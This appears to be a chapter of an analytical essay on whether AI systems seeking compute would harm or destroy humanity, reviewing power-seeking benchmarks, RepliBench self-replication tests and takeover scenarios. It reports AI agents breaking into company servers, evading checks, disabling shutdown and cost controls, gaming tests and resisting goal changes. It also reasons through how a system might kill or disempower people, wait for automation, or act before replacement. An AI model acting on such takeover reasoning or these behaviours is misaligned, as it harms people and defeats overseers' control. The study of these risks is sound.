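Tens of thousands of agents took part in OpenAI's experiments, and most never found the message board. To learn how often models will try to get more resources, researchers have to give many models the same opportunity and count how often they take it. They distinguish capability (what a model can do) from propensity (what it tends to choose when it has alternatives).

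InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, tests for instrumental behaviour in what models write. It has 76 tasks in six groups, based on the classic list of instrumental goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses it to study OLMo-3, an open language model, at different stages of its training. In the study, another language model scores each response from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off for counting it as instrumental behaviour. The share of responses that count is the model's Instrumental Rate. Because another judge might classify the same responses differently, the study also measures how often two judges agree.

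Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave models a working Linux computer to look after and recorded what they did, because a model can write about acquiring servers without trying to acquire any. The jobs were routine, such as creating an account called "auditor" that could only read certain files. In that job, the researchers checked whether the model also gave itself unrestricted access. They counted five kinds of behaviour as power-seeking, including resource acquisition (for example, diverting processing time from other programs).

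Seven leading models did 2,800 tasks in total. In some conditions the researchers told the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Language models judged the records and tended to flag too much, so Azarm and colleagues corrected the results using human labels. Each model's corrected rate was between 0% and about 5%. These rates cover all five kinds of behaviour, so grabbing resources should be rarer still. When the researchers told models outright to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates don't come from an inability to detect the behaviour.

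This near-null result counts against the idea that today's models have a strong general tendency to gather resources. But unrestricted access is of little use to a model whose job is to create one account. The models could see which tasks were coming next, so extra access might have helped later, though each task was short and they could complete it properly without any. Bostrom's thesis implies that models would seek resources much more where resources make a large difference to success. Azarm and colleagues found more pronounced faults of other kinds, including gaming the tests and resisting changes to a goal.

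In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave models a clearer reason to misbehave. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that helps get the work done. In four of them, the shortcut provides more computing power for the model's work, money to buy computing power, or time on a machine.

| Task | Official procedure | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
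| Submit a GPU training job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request more quota or priority | Use another account with higher privileges |
| Keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall | Scale the services and request an extension | Move credits from another team without approval |
| Save a training run before cost controls end it | Save or export the model and request an extension | Disable or change the controls |
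| Finish some analyses before a virtual machine closes | Request an extension and submit with the official tool | Tamper with the shutdown controls |

The researchers ran every task in eight versions. Some changed the stakes or told the model that someone was watching, two allowed the shortcut, and one blocked the official procedure so that only the shortcut could work. Ten models did each version of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers determined whether a model had taken the shortcut by checking the computer's final state, not by relying on a judge's opinion of the model's reasoning.

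Models took the extra computing power or access in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models took it in 17% of their runs, accounting for 57 of the cases, while the other eight models together took it in about 2% of theirs. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the cases. A tendency shared by all capable agents should be more evenly spread, so the differences suggest that the behavior depends on how each developer trained its models and on details of the tasks.

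Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate at which models took the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary version, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs. This agrees with what happened at OpenAI, where agents given impossible exercises went furthest. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. Models took the shortcut only 86 times in all, so they must have left it alone, and failed the task, in more than 70% of the runs where it was the only way to succeed.

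Other results depend heavily on pressure and prompt wording. *PropensityBench* (2025) increases the pressure on a model in steps, for example by shortening a deadline from more than six months to less than an hour, or by cutting the model's remaining processing power from nearly full capacity to less than 1%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that models in this benchmark often chose high-risk tools under pressure. They also describe work by Hopman and colleagues that gave models realistic opportunities to acquire resources and preserve themselves. Scheming was rare in that work, but very sensitive to short additions to the prompt that encouraged the model to act independently. The shutdown experiments showed the same sensitivity to instructions. A single percentage for how much a model seeks resources is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

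These tests also examine agents one at a time, so they can't measure whether agents follow one another, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that agents in a group behave differently. After one agent found a way in and told the others, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined. If each agent had decided alone, with a 2% chance of joining, about 11 would have done so. The comparison is rough, since the model and the situation were different.

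### Bearing on the five premises

These cases most strengthen the second premise, that a system takes whatever action best serves its goal, even one outside its task. Piper had supported it with simulated creatures and an Atari program, which never acted outside their simulation or game. The OpenAI agents went outside their exercise and broke into a real company because they expected this to help them pass a test. But the cases support only the part of the premise about acting outside the task. The agents did not choose the best action available. They went along with the group, obeyed each other's vetoes and missed the simplest way to win, which was to submit the answer they had.

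The first premise, that more compute always serves the goal better, has little bearing on these cases, since no system kept adding chips to improve an estimate. The OpenAI agents had a finite goal, which each agent would either pass or fail. They had the right answers on the first night but spent days preparing for a check that didn't exist. Their behavior was closer to that of Bostrom's agent with a modest target, which builds ever more equipment because it can't be certain it has succeeded. A finite goal gives less protection than it seems to if the system is wrong about what counts as reaching it.

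ROME's mining used GPUs that people wanted for something else, so it literally competed with them for hardware, as the third premise requires. Nothing suggests that the agent treated those people as rivals. The agents at OpenAI deceived and evaded automatic checks, but their reasoning contains little about stopping people from interfering.

The evidence is mixed on the fourth premise, that nothing else the system values outweighs the gain. In the controlled tests, the rules influenced nearly every model, usually enough to determine what the model did. At OpenAI, they were not enough once honest success was impossible. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test might still refuse to injure anyone, and the one that wouldn't delete Hugging Face's servers showed a similar limit. None of these systems had to choose between a better score and a human life.

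Hundreds of AI agents working together got into one company's servers and, soon afterwards, part of another company. They lost access once people cancelled credentials and shut down the agents' runs.

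## Whether taking computing power would require harming people

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, while the system in Piper's story uses a pathogen. For her story to happen, a system seeking other people's hardware would need a reason to go from theft to killing, and it would have to be able to kill everyone and still have working computers afterwards.

### How taking hardware could hurt people

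A system seeking more computing power might deprive people of things they need. It could take electricity, cooling and land for its computers, or take over computers that people depend on for payments, food deliveries and medical records. Kovarik and colleagues describe a more general danger, that a powerful agent could dismantle almost anything around it for resources, including the bodies and environment people need to survive.

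Running today's AI chips wouldn't require anyone to starve. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, an average of about 116 watts. If solar panels turned a fifth of that into electricity, and each of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents needed 1,000 watts, including cooling, the panels would cover about 700 square kilometres, a square 26 kilometres on a side. But if the hardware quadrupled every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did through 2025, the panels would cover all the land on Earth in about nine years. Shortages of other things would slow the growth long before that, but an open-ended objective would give a system no reason to stop at 700 square kilometres.

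A system might also attack people because they could interfere, even if they owned nothing it wanted. Kovarik and colleagues point out that people would probably object to large disruptions even if they could survive them, so removing those people in advance could be useful to the system. This motive applies most strongly to engineers, officials and soldiers, and applies to a remote farming village only if the system is planning so far ahead that the villagers' descendants might become a threat.

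Finally, a system might hurt people by accident while taking over their machines. If it cleared a cloud provider's servers to make room for its own calculations, it could delete a hospital's patient records or the software that dispatches ambulances. Causing accidental harm requires much less ability than a deliberate attack, and a clumsy system would probably cause more of it than a skilful one.

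### From theft to extinction

Axios notes that some people who give odds of AI "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The table's definitions of the last three outcomes come from Sienicki and Sienicki. The last column covers how each outcome would help or hinder a system trying to get hardware.

| Outcome | What happens to people | What the system gets |
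|---|---|---|
| Theft | They lose some computing time | A little more compute, until someone notices |
| Outages | They lose services that they rely on | More compute, and a lot of attention |
| Permanent disempowerment | They lose their influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it, perhaps while living comfortably | Nearly all the hardware, and people to maintain it |
| Irreversible collapse | Some survive, but they can't preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation | Little competition for chips, and hardly anyone to repair them |
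| Extinction | Nobody survives | No competition or interference, and no human labour |

For most purposes, a system that wanted hardware would do better to disempower people than to make them extinct. The last survivors of a catastrophe would probably live far from any data centre and use none of the world's chips, so they would not be competing with the system for hardware. Its only reason to hunt them down would be that they might interfere later.

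Sienicki and Sienicki argue, for a related reason, that extinction needs its own explanation. People live in many places and in different circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause an enormous disaster supports only part of that explanation.

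### A model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to find out when an agent would leave part of the world alone. The model divides the universe into regions, one of which has people living in it. At each step, the agent assigns its resources to regions and acts there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent maximises the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region.

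The proofs rely on what they call a "cheap lunch", a course of action that may need resources to get started but has no permanent cost. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually pay back the energy that went into making them. Suppose such a plan exists in the human region. If it supplies the resources for a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every best plan includes extracting resources from the human region whenever

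U(with) > U(without) + Δ

U(without) is the best score the agent can get in all the other regions without those resources, and U(with) is a score it can get there with them. Δ is the most that the state of the human region can change its score. For an agent that is indifferent to people, Δ is zero, so any improvement elsewhere is enough for it to take something from the human region. Suppose a city's electricity would add 3 points elsewhere. If the state of the city can change the agent's score by at most 2 points, the agent takes something from the city. If it can change the score by up to 5 points, we can't tell from the theorem what the agent does.

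Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit (marked X), and can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It scores one point for each 1 in its own region and w points for each 1 in the human region. Its own region starts as 0000, and the human region starts as 1010, the arrangement the people there prefer.

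| Weight on the human region (w) | Human region at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX |
| 0.1 | XXXX |
| 0.75 | 1X1X |
| 2 | 1111 |

If the agent gives the human region a low weight, it burns everything the people have. At a weight of 0.75, it keeps their 1s and burns their 0s. At 2, it burns parts of its own region to turn their 0s into 1s, which ruins the pattern they wanted even though the agent cares about their region. No weight makes it leave their pattern, 1010, alone. This is a good reply to the suggestion, which the paper attributes to Frank Tipler, that a powerful agent wouldn't bother with our resources because there are plenty elsewhere. An agent that finds more energy among the asteroids can still come back for the energy on Earth if collecting it uses less energy than it yields.

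But the theorem doesn't determine how the agent gets the resources. Buying electricity from the city also counts as extracting resources from that region. And the condition about permanent losses excludes many seizures, such as a war that wrecks the data centres the agent is trying to acquire.

The Bit Universe also has nobody who can fight back. Its human region is a row of four bits. Kovarik and colleagues argue that testing whether an agent could get around restrictions by acting through people requires a model that includes others who react flexibly to what the agent does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model can handle other agents only if the main agent can predict the results of its actions in regions that contain them.

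The model also doesn't fit computing power well, because its agent already knows the best plan and doesn't need a computer to find one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a version with limited agents might show a separate incentive to acquire computing power. They also say their result may have little bearing on what a particular limited algorithm would discover.

### When dealing with people is cheaper

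An AI system can get more chips by renting them, and the owners will power, cool and repair them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss earlier arguments by Hall and Waser that intelligent systems would cooperate because trade is useful for almost any goal. Hall relied partly on comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. For example, a machine that repairs servers twice as fast as a technician, but calculates a million times faster, should leave the repairs to the technician.

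Suppose a system's score is proportional to the number of working chips it has. It can rent 4 million chips or try to seize all 16 million, and a failed attempt leaves it with none. Seizing the chips has the higher expected score if the chance of success is above 4/16, or 25%. If the fighting would destroy half the chips, the chance has to be above 50%. If half the remaining chips would then fail for lack of repairs, the system would do no better by seizing the chips than by renting, even if it were certain to win.

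Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be the easiest way for an AI system to get resources from people, but only while the system isn't much more powerful than all of humanity. In the example, people are protected because they could defeat the system, a fight would be destructive, and the system needs their work. If none of that is true, the system can get all 16 million chips by seizing them, compared with 4 million by renting. Comparative advantage gives a system a reason to trade with people rather than ignore them, but no reason to prefer trade to taking everything they have. Tarsney likewise finds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for systems close to absolute power.

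Other AI systems might also be able to punish a system that seized computing power. *Responses to Critics*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses Leonard Dung's suggestion that systems with good goals could restrain those with bad ones. If half of all powerful systems were on humanity's side and the two groups bargained, people might keep about half the world's resources. But the groups might fight instead, and the safer systems might be weaker if making them safe had reduced their abilities. Even if the two groups were equally strong, it might be easy for the dangerous systems to kill people the others were trying to protect.

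### Whether a wish for power would lead to destroying humanity

Cappelen and colleagues were defending their earlier paper on "AI survival stories", which are possible reasons why humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. One is that the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. They raised doubts about this in the earlier paper, partly because AI goals would conflict with human goals and partly because nearly any goal would lead a system to seek power. They use "destroy" to cover extinction, a drastic fall in the human population, and the loss of people's ability to control their own future.

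Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict doesn't necessarily lead to destruction. Nation states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and get into serious conflicts, but nobody concludes from this alone that they will destroy humanity. That conclusion would also require a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of particular leaders. Like Thorstad, Svarc objects that Bostrom's thesis doesn't show how far an agent would go to get power.

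According to Svarc, the argument depends on the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, a system's best chance of achieving everything it cares about is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. He calls this claim Instrumental Power Risk and finds it much less plausible than Bostrom's thesis, since a capable system might also want to defer to people or avoid violence.

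Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to both points, but they doubt that the comparison with states is reassuring. States deter each other because each can seriously damage the other, but people may be unable to deter a system vastly more powerful than they are. Cappelen and colleagues are also considering a period of thousands of years, and they think states themselves might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe in that time.

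Cappelen and colleagues add that an AI system's surroundings could make its wish for power more dangerous. People might, for example, keep destroying AI systems and replacing them with better ones, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. Cappelen and colleagues would estimate the resulting risk by multiplying the chance that a system seeks power and survival (say 50%), the chance that people treat it very badly (40%) and the chance that the two together lead to catastrophe (20%). These made-up figures give 4%. They say the argument only needs to lower the probability that AI goals will turn out safe by a few percentage points, because it is one consideration among several. This is a reasonable defence of their estimate, but it means giving up the idea that a wish for power would usually be enough to make a system destroy humanity.

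Another of their critics, Kate Vredenburgh, raises the possibility that competition with AI could leave people permanently poor. Cappelen and colleagues ask why a system willing to push people down to subsistence for their resources would not also let them die. One answer is that it might still need them for work they could do while living at subsistence, such as running a power station.

### Who would keep the computers running

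Piper's system kills the people who supply it with electricity, replacement parts and new chips. If the computers fail soon afterwards, the killing defeats its own purpose. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, concludes that once enough people had died in a pandemic, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

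Meta's records from training its Llama 3 language model give a rough idea of how quickly the chips would fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training with 466 interruptions, and attributes about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on data-centre failures, gives more detail. The 16,384 H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, of which 30.1% came from GPU failures and 17.2% from failures of the chips' high-speed memory. Together these make about 198 faults, so the yearly rate is

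198 × (365 / 54) / 16,384 ≈ 8.2%

A newer training job had fewer faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on about 32,000 chips. Faults in high-speed memory and GPU computation caused 30.3% of the interruptions. At the usual eight chips per server, those faults amount to about 3.2% of the chips each year. The table counts every fault as a dead chip and starts with the world's 16 million chips.

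| Years without maintenance | Chips left if 8.2% fail each year | Chips left if 3.2% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.4 million | 13.6 million |
| 10 | 6.8 million | 11.6 million |
| 20 | 2.9 million | 8.3 million |
| 50 | 0.2 million | 3.1 million |

These figures are engineering illustrations, not forecasts. Many faults go away after a restart or a repair, so the rates overstate how many chips would fail permanently. They also leave out ageing and the failure of pumps, power supplies and network equipment, any of which could stop thousands of working chips at once. Meta also found that midday heat outdoors made training speed vary by 1% to 2% over the day.

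A system trying to become more confident in its answer would also have to deal with chips that fail without warning. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* describes a three-month record from 9,600 GPUs, with 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, in which performance degraded but no fault was reported. Some hardware problems also corrupt data without being detected, so an estimate could become less reliable as these problems accumulated with no one maintaining the hardware.

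Without people to maintain the electricity supply, chips would probably outlast it by years. A coal plant stops when the coal in its yard runs out. Dams and solar panels don't need fuel deliveries, but the equipment that carries their power to a data centre still needs repairs. An AI system that needed only a few more days of computation might finish on the remaining power. But a pandemic takes time to spread, and the power could fail while grid operators were falling ill, before the system could use all the hardware.

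Even with unlimited electricity, the growing supply of compute would start to shrink if an AI system killed the people who maintain the chips. If 8.2% of the remaining chips failed each year, the 16 million chips would provide about 195 million chip-years before the last one failed. A system that rented 1 million chips and doubled that number every year would pass that total in its eighth year. For a system that estimates by random sampling, 195 million chip-years would give only about 1.1 more digits of accuracy than one year on 1 million chips.

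### Automating the work first

A patient system could avoid this problem by waiting until machines could do all the work. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how that might happen without an early attack, starting with AI systems that can do nearly anything a person can do remotely with a computer. The hardware that trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and have them rent property and servers. They could then build factories and robots, behaving well until they were strong enough to defeat humanity.

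People might do much of the automating themselves, because it would be profitable. In a separate paper, RAND warns that a software update could turn millions of robots into tools of an AI adversary. But it expects robots to do more good than harm in most contexts, and thinks existing safety practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly.

This reply makes the scenario consistent, but it adds several assumptions. The robots must be able to maintain power stations and mines as well as data centres, and the factories must be able to make new chips and more robots. The system must also value results years or decades away, and keep its goal and its access to the machines for that long without anyone correcting or replacing it. The Cold Takes post also assumes that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, without explaining why they would.

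Waiting is especially difficult for a system that expects a newer model to replace it next year. Unless it trusts its successors to share its goal, it may have to act early or not at all. If it acts early, it still needs people to maintain its computers, which gives them some protection. They would lose that protection, and much of their bargaining power, if the system could wait until full automation.

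A system could also keep people alive and force them to maintain its machines. This would give it more hardware than killing everyone would, for as long as it could control the workers. But the workers could sabotage the machines, so the system would have to weigh their usefulness against that risk.

### What killing everyone would take

RAND's 2025 study examined whether an AI system could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team's starting hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team then looked for such a scenario involving nuclear war, disease or climate change.

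- **Nuclear war:** the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with the world's 12,000 or so warheads. Some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Disease:** the team couldn't determine whether pathogens presented a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would try to keep it out.
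- **Climate change:** ordinary warming wouldn't be enough. Mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, though the report finds it unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

Disease would suit a system that wants computers because a pathogen leaves the machines intact, whereas nuclear war would destroy many data centres and extreme heat would make others hard to cool. This advantage was not relevant to the study's question. Piper chose the method that best fits the motive, though her system would still have to reach the survivors and keep the power on.

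According to Scientific American, an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without them. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That makes it very unlikely that an AI system would cause extinction as a side effect of carelessly taking hardware, at least by these methods. It is less reassuring about Piper's system, which intends to kill everyone to get the hardware.

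The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI system that had taken control by threats could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

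This is a strong criticism if the concern is loss of control, which requires much less than extinction. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, and an AI system would also need some way to enforce its threats. A commenter on the post also points out that RAND deliberately limited its study to extinction. The Rotterdam example suggests that Piper's ending is less likely, because people who surrender can be put to work.

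Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis, from October 2026, considers more pathways than RAND did, including human misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers. It doesn't estimate a probability of extinction. For a system acting on its own, it examines capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and the weakness of safeguards. A system can be excellent at planning and still lack access to a laboratory, or lose its servers before its plan is complete. Piper's word "sophisticated" covers at most two or three of these conditions.

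Researchers have tested some of the abilities a system would need to stay out of people's control. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure whether models could copy themselves. The tests cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) off the computers where they are stored, installing copies on new computers, and keeping them running for long periods.

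In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models consistently did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They did much worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines, and they struggled with identity checks. The best model had a success rate above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. The institute concluded that models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving rapidly.

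The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI found that several of these abilities had improved further by the third quarter of 2025, but only in controlled and simplified environments. Developers have released much more capable models since then. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software or services that the targets rely on. An AI system could use such attacks to get onto many machines, but those machines would still depend on people for power and repairs.
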